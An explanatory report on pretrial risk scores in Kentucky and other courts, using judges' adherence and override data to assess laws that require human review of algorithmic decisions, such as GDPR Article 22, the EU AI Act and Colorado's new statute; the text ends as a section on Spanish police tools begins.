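# What Criminal Justice Risk Scores Show About Mandated Human Review of AI

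## What is a risk score, and what is the judge supposed to add?

A pretrial risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest while awaiting trial. Courts in much of the United States give these scores to the judges who decide whether people go home or stay in jail after an arrest. The judge sees the score alongside other facts about the case and may depart from it.

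Many laws on artificial intelligence now allow an algorithm to inform a high-stakes decision as long as a person considers its output, approves it or has the power to change it. This requirement, called mandated human review, rests on the assumption that the person will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Courts are a good place to check that assumption because they have long worked this way. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Court records can show the risk level a defendant received, what the judge did and, for defendants who went free, what happened afterwards.

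### The bail decision

After an arrest, police book the person into jail and a judge sets the terms of release. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return (release on own recognizance), set money bail that the defendant must post before leaving, or order detention without bail. The legal aim is to set the least restrictive terms that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. No court has yet found the defendant guilty. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites an estimate that people awaiting trial make up two-thirds of American jail inmates.

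McKay gives the example of Keith White. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested him in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while they are there.

Judges usually make these decisions "in the span of a few minutes", according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021). In many places, the defendant attends a hearing. In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the defendant and then telephones a judge, within 24 hours of booking. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. In Utah, judges make the first decision without a conversation. They log into an online system to read the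 charges, a paragraph or two of sworn narrative from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they choose to look up and, in some cases, a risk score, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

### From answers to a level

Developers build these tools from records of past defendants. They look for facts that correlated with missed court dates or new arrests, and give more points to those with stronger correlations. Kentucky's pretrial agency built its own tool by fitting a regression model to the state's data. The version used from March 2011 to mid-2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions, all of which Albright lists.

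The last column below shows how an invented defendant would score. She has a full-time job but moved to the county four months ago. She faces a shoplifting charge while an earlier case is still open, and she has one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in a misdemeanor case.

| Question | Answer that adds points | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past year? | No | 2 | 2 |
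| Verified means of support? | No | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanor? | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor convictions? | Yes | 2 | 2 |
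| Prior felony convictions? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 24 | 13 |

Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer told the judge only the level, so the judge would hear "moderate" for this defendant, just as for someone with 6 points. One missed court date on a criminal traffic charge would raise her total to 14 and make her high risk.

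The weights were open to revision. Until March 17, 2011, a pending case added 5 points and a missed court date 4, and the high category began at 13. If the example defendant had that extra traffic violation and a reference willing to come to court with her (an item in the old version), she would score 12 under the old rules and 14 under the new ones, moving from moderate to high with no change in her record.

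The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which replaced Kentucky's checklist in July 2013 and is now used in dozens of jurisdictions, works in much the same way. It uses age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. The points are converted into two scales from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence, according to *How the PSA Works*, the official guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The weights come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and the developers simplified them to make scoring easier (Stanford Law School fact sheet, 2019). Some tools use more factors, such as the one in Washington, D.C., which uses 43, including drug test results (APPR, *Pretrial Assessment Tools*, 2023).

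In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most deployed risk instruments rest on older statistical techniques. They found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A Kentucky judge who had the twelve answers could have checked the score's arithmetic by hand.

### The same prediction, different advice

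A risk level becomes a recommendation when somebody attaches an action to it. Kentucky's legislature did this in June 2011 with a new statute that recommended release without money bail for low and moderate scores. About 90% of cases fell below the cut-off of 14, but judges had previously granted release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. With a cut-off of 2, money bail would have been recommended more often than judges were already setting it.

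The defendant with 13 points gets a recommendation of release under only the first of these three rules, though her predicted risk is the same under all of them. The PSA separates prediction from recommendation in this way. Its scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. A judge who rejects a recommendation may doubt the forecast, or may accept it and disagree with the legislature about how much risk to tolerate. Only a judge who doubts the forecast could correct a prediction error, but both kinds of rejection look the same in a court's records.

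Predicting risk is also different from advising a judge what to do. A score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene. Imai and colleagues point out that it gives no information about what an intervention would change. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and some would be arrested again either way. Cash bail prevents a new arrest for a third group and causes one for a fourth. A judge cannot tell from a high score which group a defendant belongs to. Kentucky's data gave some reason to worry about the fourth group. A 2010 study, *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation*, found that low-risk people under special conditions such as drug testing did worse than the average low-risk person on release, though it could not establish that the conditions were the cause.

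### How accurate the tools are

Researchers mostly report accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". If we pick two released defendants at random, one who later missed court or was arrested again and one who did neither, the AUC is the probability that the tool gave the first a higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

For pretrial tools the range is 0.64 to 0.73, according to *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 11 studies covering six instruments. The review rates this as "good to excellent", although a tool at the bottom of the range gets the order wrong in about 36 pairs out of 100. The rating makes more sense when the tools are compared with judges working alone, which Desmarais and colleagues argue in *The Empirical Case* is the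 fair benchmark. They cite decades of research in which statistical predictions beat unaided human judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are more cautious and call the comparisons between algorithms and humans mixed. Simulated tasks leave out much of what real judges see, and in real courts nobody observes how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

An AUC also conceals how often a "high risk" label is correct. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows that this depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Write *b* for the odds of the outcome in the whole population, and *L* for how many times more often the tool flags people who will have the outcome than people who will not. The share of flags that are correct is then

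*Lb* / (1 + *Lb*).

Violent rearrest before trial is rare, between 2% and 5% in most jurisdictions. In a group of 1,000 released defendants, 30 of whom will be rearrested for violence, a tool might flag 40% of those 30 and 10% of everybody else. Its *L* would be 4, within the range of 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for current instruments. It would flag 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so about one flag in nine would be right. The rate of rearrest for any offense is higher, roughly 20% to 30%. At a rate of 25%, more than half the flags from a tool with the same *L* would be correct.

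These tools can predict violence much better than chance, as their defenders maintain, even if most people with a violence flag would not have been violent. KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice* shows a similar pattern for broader labels in Kentucky, where 63% of released defendants in the group at highest risk of missing court still appeared, and 76% of those with a higher risk of reoffending faced no new charge before trial in 2018.

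Pollanen's formula also applies to human judgment. A judge who senses that a particular defendant is dangerous is predicting a rare event, and will usually be wrong unless the judge's information is far more predictive than a criminal record.

### The case for a judge

The usual argument for keeping a person in charge starts from private information, meaning facts that the reviewer can see and the algorithm does not use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. A Fresno County court leaflet, *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, lists both lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances. With enough of this information, a judge could identify a moderate-risk defendant who is about to flee, or a high-risk one whose old convictions no longer indicate much risk.

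But how much private information a judge has depends on the procedure. Utah's judges hear from no lawyers and never see the defendant. Albright listened to eight sample calls from Kentucky and found that the judge learned the defendant's name, age, risk information and charges, and heard a description of the incident that quoted the police report. The police account is therefore the main information the judge has beyond the checklist. A live hearing provides more information, but some of it is noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge can be swayed by the defendant's demeanor, which reveals little about risk, and by the judge's own fatigue.

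Besides predicting risk, a judge can apply values. The Kentucky checklist counts caring for a child as a means of support, which keeps a point off the score, but it has no entry for what would happen to the child if the parent went to jail. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that a person can weigh morally relevant facts that were never available to the algorithm, and that people may see an individual human decision as more legitimate than the application of a rule. This argument for involving a judge would hold even if the judge predicted no better than the tool.

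The judge is also supposed to add responsibility. Courts assure the public that a judge always makes the final decision, as California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* does, and a judge, unlike a checklist, can answer for that decision. But judges mostly have to answer for releasing defendants who then commit crimes, because everyone can see that mistake. When a judge jails someone who would have returned to court without trouble, nobody finds out. This uneven accountability may make judges more careful, but it may also just make them harsher.

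### Four tests of review

Whether review delivers any of this is an empirical matter. In what follows, an override is a decision that departs from the recommendation in either direction, and review is substantive if it changes outputs mainly when they are wrong, without adding new errors or unjustified disparities. Four questions make that definition testable:

1. Does the reviewer ever depart from the output?
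2. Are the departures aimed at errors?
3. Do they improve accuracy overall?
4. Do they treat groups alike?

An example shows why none of the first three is enough alone. Suppose a tool's recommendations are right in 70 cases out of 100, the judge has only two options, and all mistakes count equally. A judge who always agrees with the tool also gets 70 right, so the review takes time and corrects none of the 30 errors. This is true whether the judge shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or looks hard at every case and finds no reason to differ.

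If the judge overrides 20 recommendations picked at random, on average 14 right ones become wrong and 6 wrong ones become right, so the number of correct decisions falls from 70 to 62. A high override rate shows that the judge doesn't simply accept every recommendation, but it is not evidence of good review.

Suppose next that the judge has some skill, and that 8 of the 20 overridden recommendations were wrong. That is better than chance, but the overrides still correct 8 errors and introduce 12, leaving 66 correct decisions. Overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them correct errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask whether overrides add private information or bring back human mistakes, and a single judge can easily do both. The one-half threshold changes if a court considers needless detention worse than a missed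 hearing, or the reverse, so anyone applying the accuracy test has to state which errors count and how much.

The test of equal treatment compares people from different groups who have the same score. A disparate deviation occurs when judges depart from the recommendation more often for one group, or in a harsher direction. This is not proof of bias, because the judge may know something relevant and the same score may not carry the same risk in every group. Three comparisons in the review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues found notably weaker prediction for defendants of color than for white defendants. Still, the test can detect unequal treatment that the accuracy test misses. A judge who noticed overstated risk only in white defendants would get more cases right than the tool, but would leave Black defendants with the same overstated scores in jail.

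## What do laws on human review of AI require?

Current laws on human review give some detail about who the reviewer should be but almost none about whether the review has to improve anything. They impose four kinds of duty on organizations: not basing a decision on the algorithm's output alone, having a person make the decision, making sure a person can intervene, and reviewing a decision when the affected person asks. Many statutes combine two or more of these. The most detailed American definitions of review, from Colorado and California, take effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's main rules on overseeing high-risk AI apply from December 2027.

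### Decisions that rest on the output alone

The most widely copied rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate EU directive puts similar limits on police and other criminal law enforcement bodies.

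Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made this harder. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only an outline of its method, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

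The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every instance. The judges reasoned that counting only the lender's final act would usually leave applicants without an explanation. The agency would owe them none because it had decided nothing, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

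After SCHUFA, the adherence rate matters legally, although the Court set no threshold above which a lender draws too strongly on a score. But adherence is a poor guide to the quality of review. If a reviewer always agrees with the tool, a court applying SCHUFA would probably treat the score as the decision. A reviewer who overrides recommendations at random has a much better claim to be the real decision-maker, yet makes more mistakes, as the earlier example showed. A reviewer can therefore satisfy Article 22, which is meant to prevent decisions made by machines alone, while making the decisions worse.

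The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was the product of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, which includes risk scoring. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can specify by regulation what does and does not qualify.

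The same Act also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Organizations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

### A person must decide

Virginia's House Bill 1642, in force since July 1, 2025, is the law closest to the bail setting. It covers decisions on pretrial detention or release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, among others. The judicial officer or other person responsible for such a decision must make it, and a human decision-maker must be involved. Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation or prediction on any ground the law already allows.

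Virginia's statute adds little to what courts were already doing. A judge who orders detention seconds after reading "high risk" has made the decision, just as much as one who first spends an hour on the file. Virginia doesn't specify what the judge must know about the tool or what else the judge must look at. Kentucky's 2011 statute, by contrast, attached a recommended outcome to the score.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making similarly requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact. Courts have relied on the same idea, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016) when it allowed risk scores in sentencing.

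*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) counts the White House's 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence among the policies that treat a human reviewer as the default safeguard. The framework is a policy proposal, so it doesn't require human review. Separately, in April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to arrange human oversight of "high-impact" AI, train operators and provide a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't apply to state courts, where most bail decisions are made.

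### A person must be able to intervene

The EU AI Act of 2024 has much more detailed requirements. It splits the duty to ensure human review between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organization that uses it.

Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

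Article 26 requires the user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify how much time a reviewer should have, though "support" could be read to include time.

The Act's high-risk list includes tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending and tools that help judges apply the law to facts. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week before that date, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

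Since February 2025, a related part of the Act has banned AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already grounded in objective facts linked to a crime, so here too a tool's legality can depend on a person's involvement.

### The affected person may ask for review

California and Colorado both let people take an unfavorable decision to a human reviewer, but they have very different rules for decisions that involved a human reviewer from the start.

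California's new regulations under its consumer privacy law apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the test in *A view from DC*, a column for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. A business is outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Otherwise, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Exceptions include one for some hiring and admissions tools.

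A California business that adds a competent reviewer no longer has to meet the other duties, such as notifying people before it uses the technology and letting them appeal. The public benefits from this exchange if the reviewer catches mistakes, but otherwise people lose these protections and get little in return.

Colorado's law covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Having an employee check the result does not take the tool out of scope. The law applies to jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. When a decision in one of these areas goes against someone, that person can request "meaningful human review", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines as review by a person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision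 who:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations and types of input, and the main factors behind it.

The definition's first item would bar a reviewer from reading only the score and a summary, and its third effectively bans automation bias. But the definition would not apply to a judge setting bail in Denver, because criminal justice is not on the list of covered areas.

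Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General filed in August 2026 include an example of how the right might work. A landlord's software gives an applicant a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage, based on rental history and credit score, and the landlord charges a larger deposit. Under the draft, the landlord must disclose the score and the data behind it. The applicant can ask the landlord to correct a false entry, such as someone else's eviction. But the statute does not require anyone to correct a prediction or a score, so an applicant whose data are accurate can dispute the 82 only through human review.

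This right is also limited, since a business must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft would reverse that presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. It would also make review what the law firm Seyfarth calls "a staffed, documented process", with an independent reviewer where feasible. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

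Colorado's governor signed the bill on May 14, 2026, replacing a 2024 law that never took effect. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In late October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules, or in stages. It complained that the state would publish those rules only shortly before the January deadline and had not estimated what compliance would cost (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

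### What the reviewer must have, and who checks the review

| Law | Main duty | What the reviewer must have | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision on automated processing alone, with exceptions; human intervention on request | Not defined in the article | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards, including human intervention, where no person was meaningfully involved | "Meaningful" involvement, not defined further | In force since February 2026 |
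| Virginia House Bill 1642 | A person must decide | Legal responsibility for the decision | In force since July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A person must be able to intervene | Competence, training, authority, support; ability to interpret and override the output | Applies from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| California regulations | Opt-out or human appeal if no qualified person was involved | Knowledge of how to use the output, other relevant information, authority | Apply from January 1, 2027 |
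| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Human review on request after an adverse decision | Authority, training, primary evidence, information about the tool | Applies from January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. This omission is significant because a reviewer with training, authority and a full case file could still have only two minutes to read it.

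None of these laws requires an organization to count how often its reviewers change an output or to check whether the changes were right. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems operate, which is different from monitoring the people who oversee them. Colorado businesses must keep records for three years to show that they complied. The statute's examples are version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes made to reduce risk, and a company could keep all of these without recording whether reviewers changed any outputs.

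Colorado's official reporting has the same gap. The Colorado General Assembly's May 6 version of *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) required the attorney general to report every year on the number of enforcement actions and on how many companies got a chance to fix a violation first. Even if legislators could learn from such a report that every company had a trained reviewer with full authority, they couldn't learn whether those reviewers had ever corrected a mistake.

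### Green's case against relying on review

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that lawmakers have skipped the most important question, whether people can do what these laws expect of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court cases about two contested kinds of American tool, risk scores in criminal justice and a child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation, reading academic and news coverage, and looking up material from the organizations that sell or run the tools. Green then sorted them into three groups by their central principle.

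Twenty of the surveyed policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, as GDPR Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasize human discretion, usually by stating that staff or judges can override the tool. Seven call for "meaningful" human input. The sample was not random, so these counts don't show how common each approach is among the world's policies. The discretion group is large mainly because the search included ten documents about the two American tools, all of which fell into that group. The survey is better evidence of the assumptions that policymakers share.

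Green first argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies prescribe. Rules against solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial cases, because public agencies already have a person make the final decision in settings such as criminal justice. These rules may also encourage rubber-stamping. Green also reads the research as showing that people use discretion poorly, tending to accept bad algorithmic advice and reject good advice. In one evaluation of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

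Green found no document that precisely defined "meaningful" input, but the documents suggested that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output. Green considers each of these either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

The complaint about definitions is now partly out of date, because California's test and Colorado's definition make all three components legal requirements. The more serious objection still applies, because requiring that a reviewer "does not default to the system output" doesn't make the reviewer better at telling a good output from a bad one.

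The second flaw follows from the first. If review does not work but people believe it does, agencies will adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. The people who built or bought the tool can then blame the frontline employee who failed to override it. Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm, and any human review of it, before they may use it.

The second flaw Green identifies depends on the first, and the evidence for the first is mixed. The London officers trusted their system too much, while American judges in the studies Green cites frequently rejected recommendations to release people. Both may be failures of oversight, but a warning about automation bias would address only the officers' error. Some of the judges' overrides may also reflect a lower tolerance for risk than the legislature's, which is a different problem from being bad at spotting errors. Green also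 acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, where an evaluation found that staff were able to override many of the tool's mistakes. The research gives good reason to distrust an untested review requirement, but it does not establish that review must fail everywhere.

### Reasons for review that do not depend on accuracy

Supporters can also reply that these laws were always meant to do more than fix mistakes. In its AI Act proposal, the European Commission defended human oversight as necessary to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, and other policymakers appeal to human dignity. Three of their reasons would still hold even if studies found that reviewers predict no better than the algorithm.

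The first reason is dignity. An algorithm treats everyone with the same inputs alike, but many people believe the government owes them a decision based on their own circumstances. Green criticizes oversight laws but accepts that doing justice to an individual takes human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites studies in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanizing. This reason is strongest for decisions like jailing someone before trial, which seriously harms a person the state has not convicted. It is much weaker for routine decisions, and Green doubts that a general right to a human decision would be wise.

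The second is contestability. To challenge a decision, people need to know about it, give their side and reach someone with the power to change it. The Colorado applicant with the score of 82 might have a short rental history because they spent two years living with a sick parent. The data are accurate, and the score may be a fair average for people with similar records. Under the August draft, the landlord need not accept any further information until the applicant asks for human review, so without that right the landlord would never have to accept an explanation about the parent.

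Finally, a human decision-maker can be held accountable. Voters, appeals courts and journalists can demand an official's reasons and judge whether they are sound. But this works only if the official had a fair chance to decide differently. Spatola warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", in which an employee is formally responsible but has neither the time nor the incentive to question the tool. Holding that employee accountable would punish the wrong person and leave the tool unchanged.

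These reasons also require reviewers to give each case individual attention, hear arguments and explain their decisions. Rubber-stamping does none of this, so it fails here as badly as it does on accuracy. A reviewer who listens carefully would meet all of these requirements even if their prediction was worse than the tool's. How much the lower accuracy matters depends on who bears the extra errors.

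When a rejected applicant in Colorado asks for review, the worst likely result is that the rejection stands. Green objects that many people will not know about such a right or have the means to use it, and that the harm may be done before the review is over. Bail judges review every defendant without being asked, which solves that problem. But a judge can also give a defendant individual attention and then jail them when the recommendation was to release them.

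## Do judges defer to the scores or ignore them?

American judges often override risk scores. A 2011 Kentucky law called for releasing most defendants without money bail, but judges declined to do so in more than two-thirds of those cases. Spanish police officers, by contrast, accept about 95% of the scores from a tool that predicts repeat domestic violence.

### Kentucky's default

By 2010, Kentucky's jail and prison population had been growing for a decade and was straining the state budget. The legislature responded with *House Bill 463*, a criminal justice package of about 150 pages. The Kentucky General Assembly's official record shows that the bill passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the House 96 to 1. The governor signed it on March 3, 2011, and the bail provisions took effect on June 8.

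The bill made the risk level a required part of the judge's phone call with the pretrial officer, where it had been optional. It also created a presumptive default, an outcome that the law prescribes for a given score unless the judge gives a reason to depart from it. For defendants with low or moderate scores, about 90% of the total, the default was release without money bail. High scores had no default.

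Kentucky's law required release for many defendants but left judges room to depart from the score. Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant released on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment up front. Moderate-risk defendants get the same terms, though the court must also consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. But the court itself decides how much risk a defendant poses, so a judge could hear "moderate", decide that this particular defendant was likely to flee, and set money bail. As first enacted, the section did not mention the score. An amendment in July 2012 required courts to consider it along with other factors, and the section still had that wording in January 2025.

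Albright reports that a judge could override the default by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. Under the same section of the statute, defendants who cannot pay bail earn a credit of $100 toward it for each day in jail, and a judge who refuses to release someone on that credit must explain why in a written order. The section has no such requirement for a judge who sets money bail for a low-risk defendant in the first place. According to The Intercept, nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

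### What the judges did

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases in Kentucky, where the default for defendants with low or moderate scores was release without money bail. If judges had always followed that default, about 90% of defendants would have been granted such release at the first bail decision, but only 29% were. Even if all of those 29% had low or moderate scores, judges followed the default in at most just under a third of the cases where it applied.

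That 29% is slightly lower than the 32% Albright gives for the period before the law, but Albright uses a narrower sample. It includes only first decisions by district judges and leaves out cases that the bill's changes to policing might have affected, so the difference doesn't show that judges became harsher.

Judges became more lenient at first. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, according to The Intercept's account of Stevenson's research. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

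The reform had an even smaller effect on who left jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the pretrial release rate, which includes people who pay bail, rose from 63% to 67% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Full adherence would have released all of them, so the reform achieved about a ninth of the possible 37-point gain. Stevenson's article gives the same 4-point rise for defendants at all risk levels, but nine in ten were low or moderate risk, so the two groups are nearly the same. The 13-point change in bail terms probably produced only a 4-point change in release because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway.

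Even the 4-point rise in the release rate did not last, and within a couple of years the rate was lower than before the reform. The Intercept reports that the 2013 switch to the PSA had no effect on how many people were released.

The case of Demontez Campbell shows how people can blame the score for a judge's override. Police arrested Campbell, then 29, for burglary after what he describes as a domestic dispute at his house in Hardin County. He had a record of theft and drug charges, and his official address was in Louisville, about an hour away, so the authorities considered him a flight risk. His score was moderate. The judge set bail at $15,000, which Campbell could not pay on his wages from Subway. He spent six months in jail, then pleaded guilty and received five years of probation. Campbell told The Intercept that the risk assessment made him feel convicted before he had been. But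 the default for a moderate score was release without money bail, which would have sent him home. The judge departed from that default and may have had a good reason, since the address was a fact about Campbell in particular.

### Overriding is different from ignoring

Whether a judge's decision matches a recommendation doesn't show whether the judge considered it. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges were already granting release without money bail in about a third of cases, so they would have matched roughly a third of the later recommendations without seeing them. An adherence rate of just under a third could therefore mean that the default had no influence.

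The early jump in lenient decisions in Kentucky suggests that the recommendations had some effect on judges. Albright also compared cases near the cut-off and found that the recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Kentucky's judges mostly kept to their own practice but deferred to the recommendations in a minority of cases.

Judges elsewhere in the United States have resisted too. In Harris County, Texas, they departed from as many as 66% of pretrial staff's recommendations to release people, according to *Judging Risk*, a *California Law Review* article. Pennsylvania is a clearer example. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) finds that judges there "overwhelmingly ignore" the recommendations of a sentencing instrument that the state introduced in 2020. Even strong supporters of risk assessment in the state criticized this tool, so a general dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the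 judges' behavior.

### How much depends on the judge

Statewide averages hide large differences between judges and between counties. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did. *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that 17% of all defendants in Boyd County got release without money bail in 2018, compared with 65% in neighboring Lawrence County. Defendants in the two counties may differ in risk, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that size.

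A RAND study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), found a similar spread in how often judges followed recommendations to release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. RAND's summary does not name the jurisdiction. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped to predict adherence, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges.

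The RAND researchers also found that judges with high adherence released more than three times as many people as judges with low adherence, yet recidivism rates did not differ between the two groups' defendants. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where adherence was higher. The researchers conclude that if low-adherence judges followed the tool more often, they could release more people and reduce those disparities without affecting public safety.

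This is some of the best evidence that many harsh overrides achieve little, but it depends on a fair comparison between the two groups of judges. If judges in different districts see different kinds of defendants, the cases they were assigned could explain some of the similarity in recidivism. The projection also assumes that the additional people released would behave like those the more lenient judges already release.

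Kentucky later tried removing the judge from some cases, with a program that automatically released without bail people arrested for low-level offenses. Albright (2025) estimates in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the program cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Automatic release therefore greatly reduced detention, as the 2011 default was supposed to do, but these were low-level cases, and the same trade-off might not hold for everyone the default covered.

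### Officials who almost always agree

Users of two well-known Spanish tools behave very differently from Kentucky's judges. The first tool, VioGén, helps police protect women who report domestic violence. An officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters the answers, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. The officer then arranges the protection measures for that level. Police interview her again at intervals that depend on the score.

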